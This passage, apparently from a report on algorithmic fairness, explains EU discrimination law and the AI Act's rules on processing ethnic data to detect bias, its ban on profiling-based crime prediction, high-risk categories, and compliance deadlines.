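European law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a trait such as race or sex. A neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. A separate threshold for each ethnic group looks like direct discrimination. The law allows some positive action, but in *Abrahamsson* (2000) the EU's Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule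 that gave university posts to adequately qualified women over better-qualified men. The main equality directives cover areas such as work and, for race, social benefits, but not pretrial detention, where national constitutions and human rights law matter more.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals separately with the data needed to find bias. European data protection law gives special protection to information such as ethnicity, religion and health. Article 10(5) of the Act let the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, process such data when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider had to meet several conditions:

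- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough.
- The provider limits access and reuse, and protects the data with measures such as pseudonyms.
- Nobody else receives the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider records why it needed the data.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved this permission into a new Article 4a and kept the strict necessity test. It also extended the permission to organizations that use a high-risk system and to the providers and users of other AI systems. A city that buys a tool can therefore test it for ethnic bias itself instead of relying on the seller. Sex, age and nationality are not among the specially protected categories, so Amsterdam did not need this permission to compare Dutch nationals with others.

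The permission to process data for correcting bias suits auditing and constrained training much better than group-specific thresholds, because a developer can delete ethnic data after training, while thresholds set by ethnicity require it for every new decision. The permission also doesn't make the resulting decision lawful under discrimination law. In criminal matters, a separate directive, 2016/680, allows authorities to use ethnic data only when strictly necessary and bans profiling that leads to ethnic discrimination.

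The AI Act's ban on tools that predict reoffending is narrower than Nguyen and colleagues describe. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited tools that assess a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It exempts tools that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Other tools that police, prosecutors or prison authorities use to assess the risk of offending or reoffending are high-risk under Annex III, so they are legal but regulated. A tool based on a person's current charge and convictions, with an official making the assessment, would probably be high-risk, while one based only on a personality questionnaire would be banned. Systems that evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits are also high-risk, which could cover a successor to Amsterdam's Smart Check.

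The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination and to take steps to prevent them. It does not specify which error rate to equalize or how large a gap is acceptable. These requirements were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including criminal justice and benefits. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. The 2024 Act gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply.
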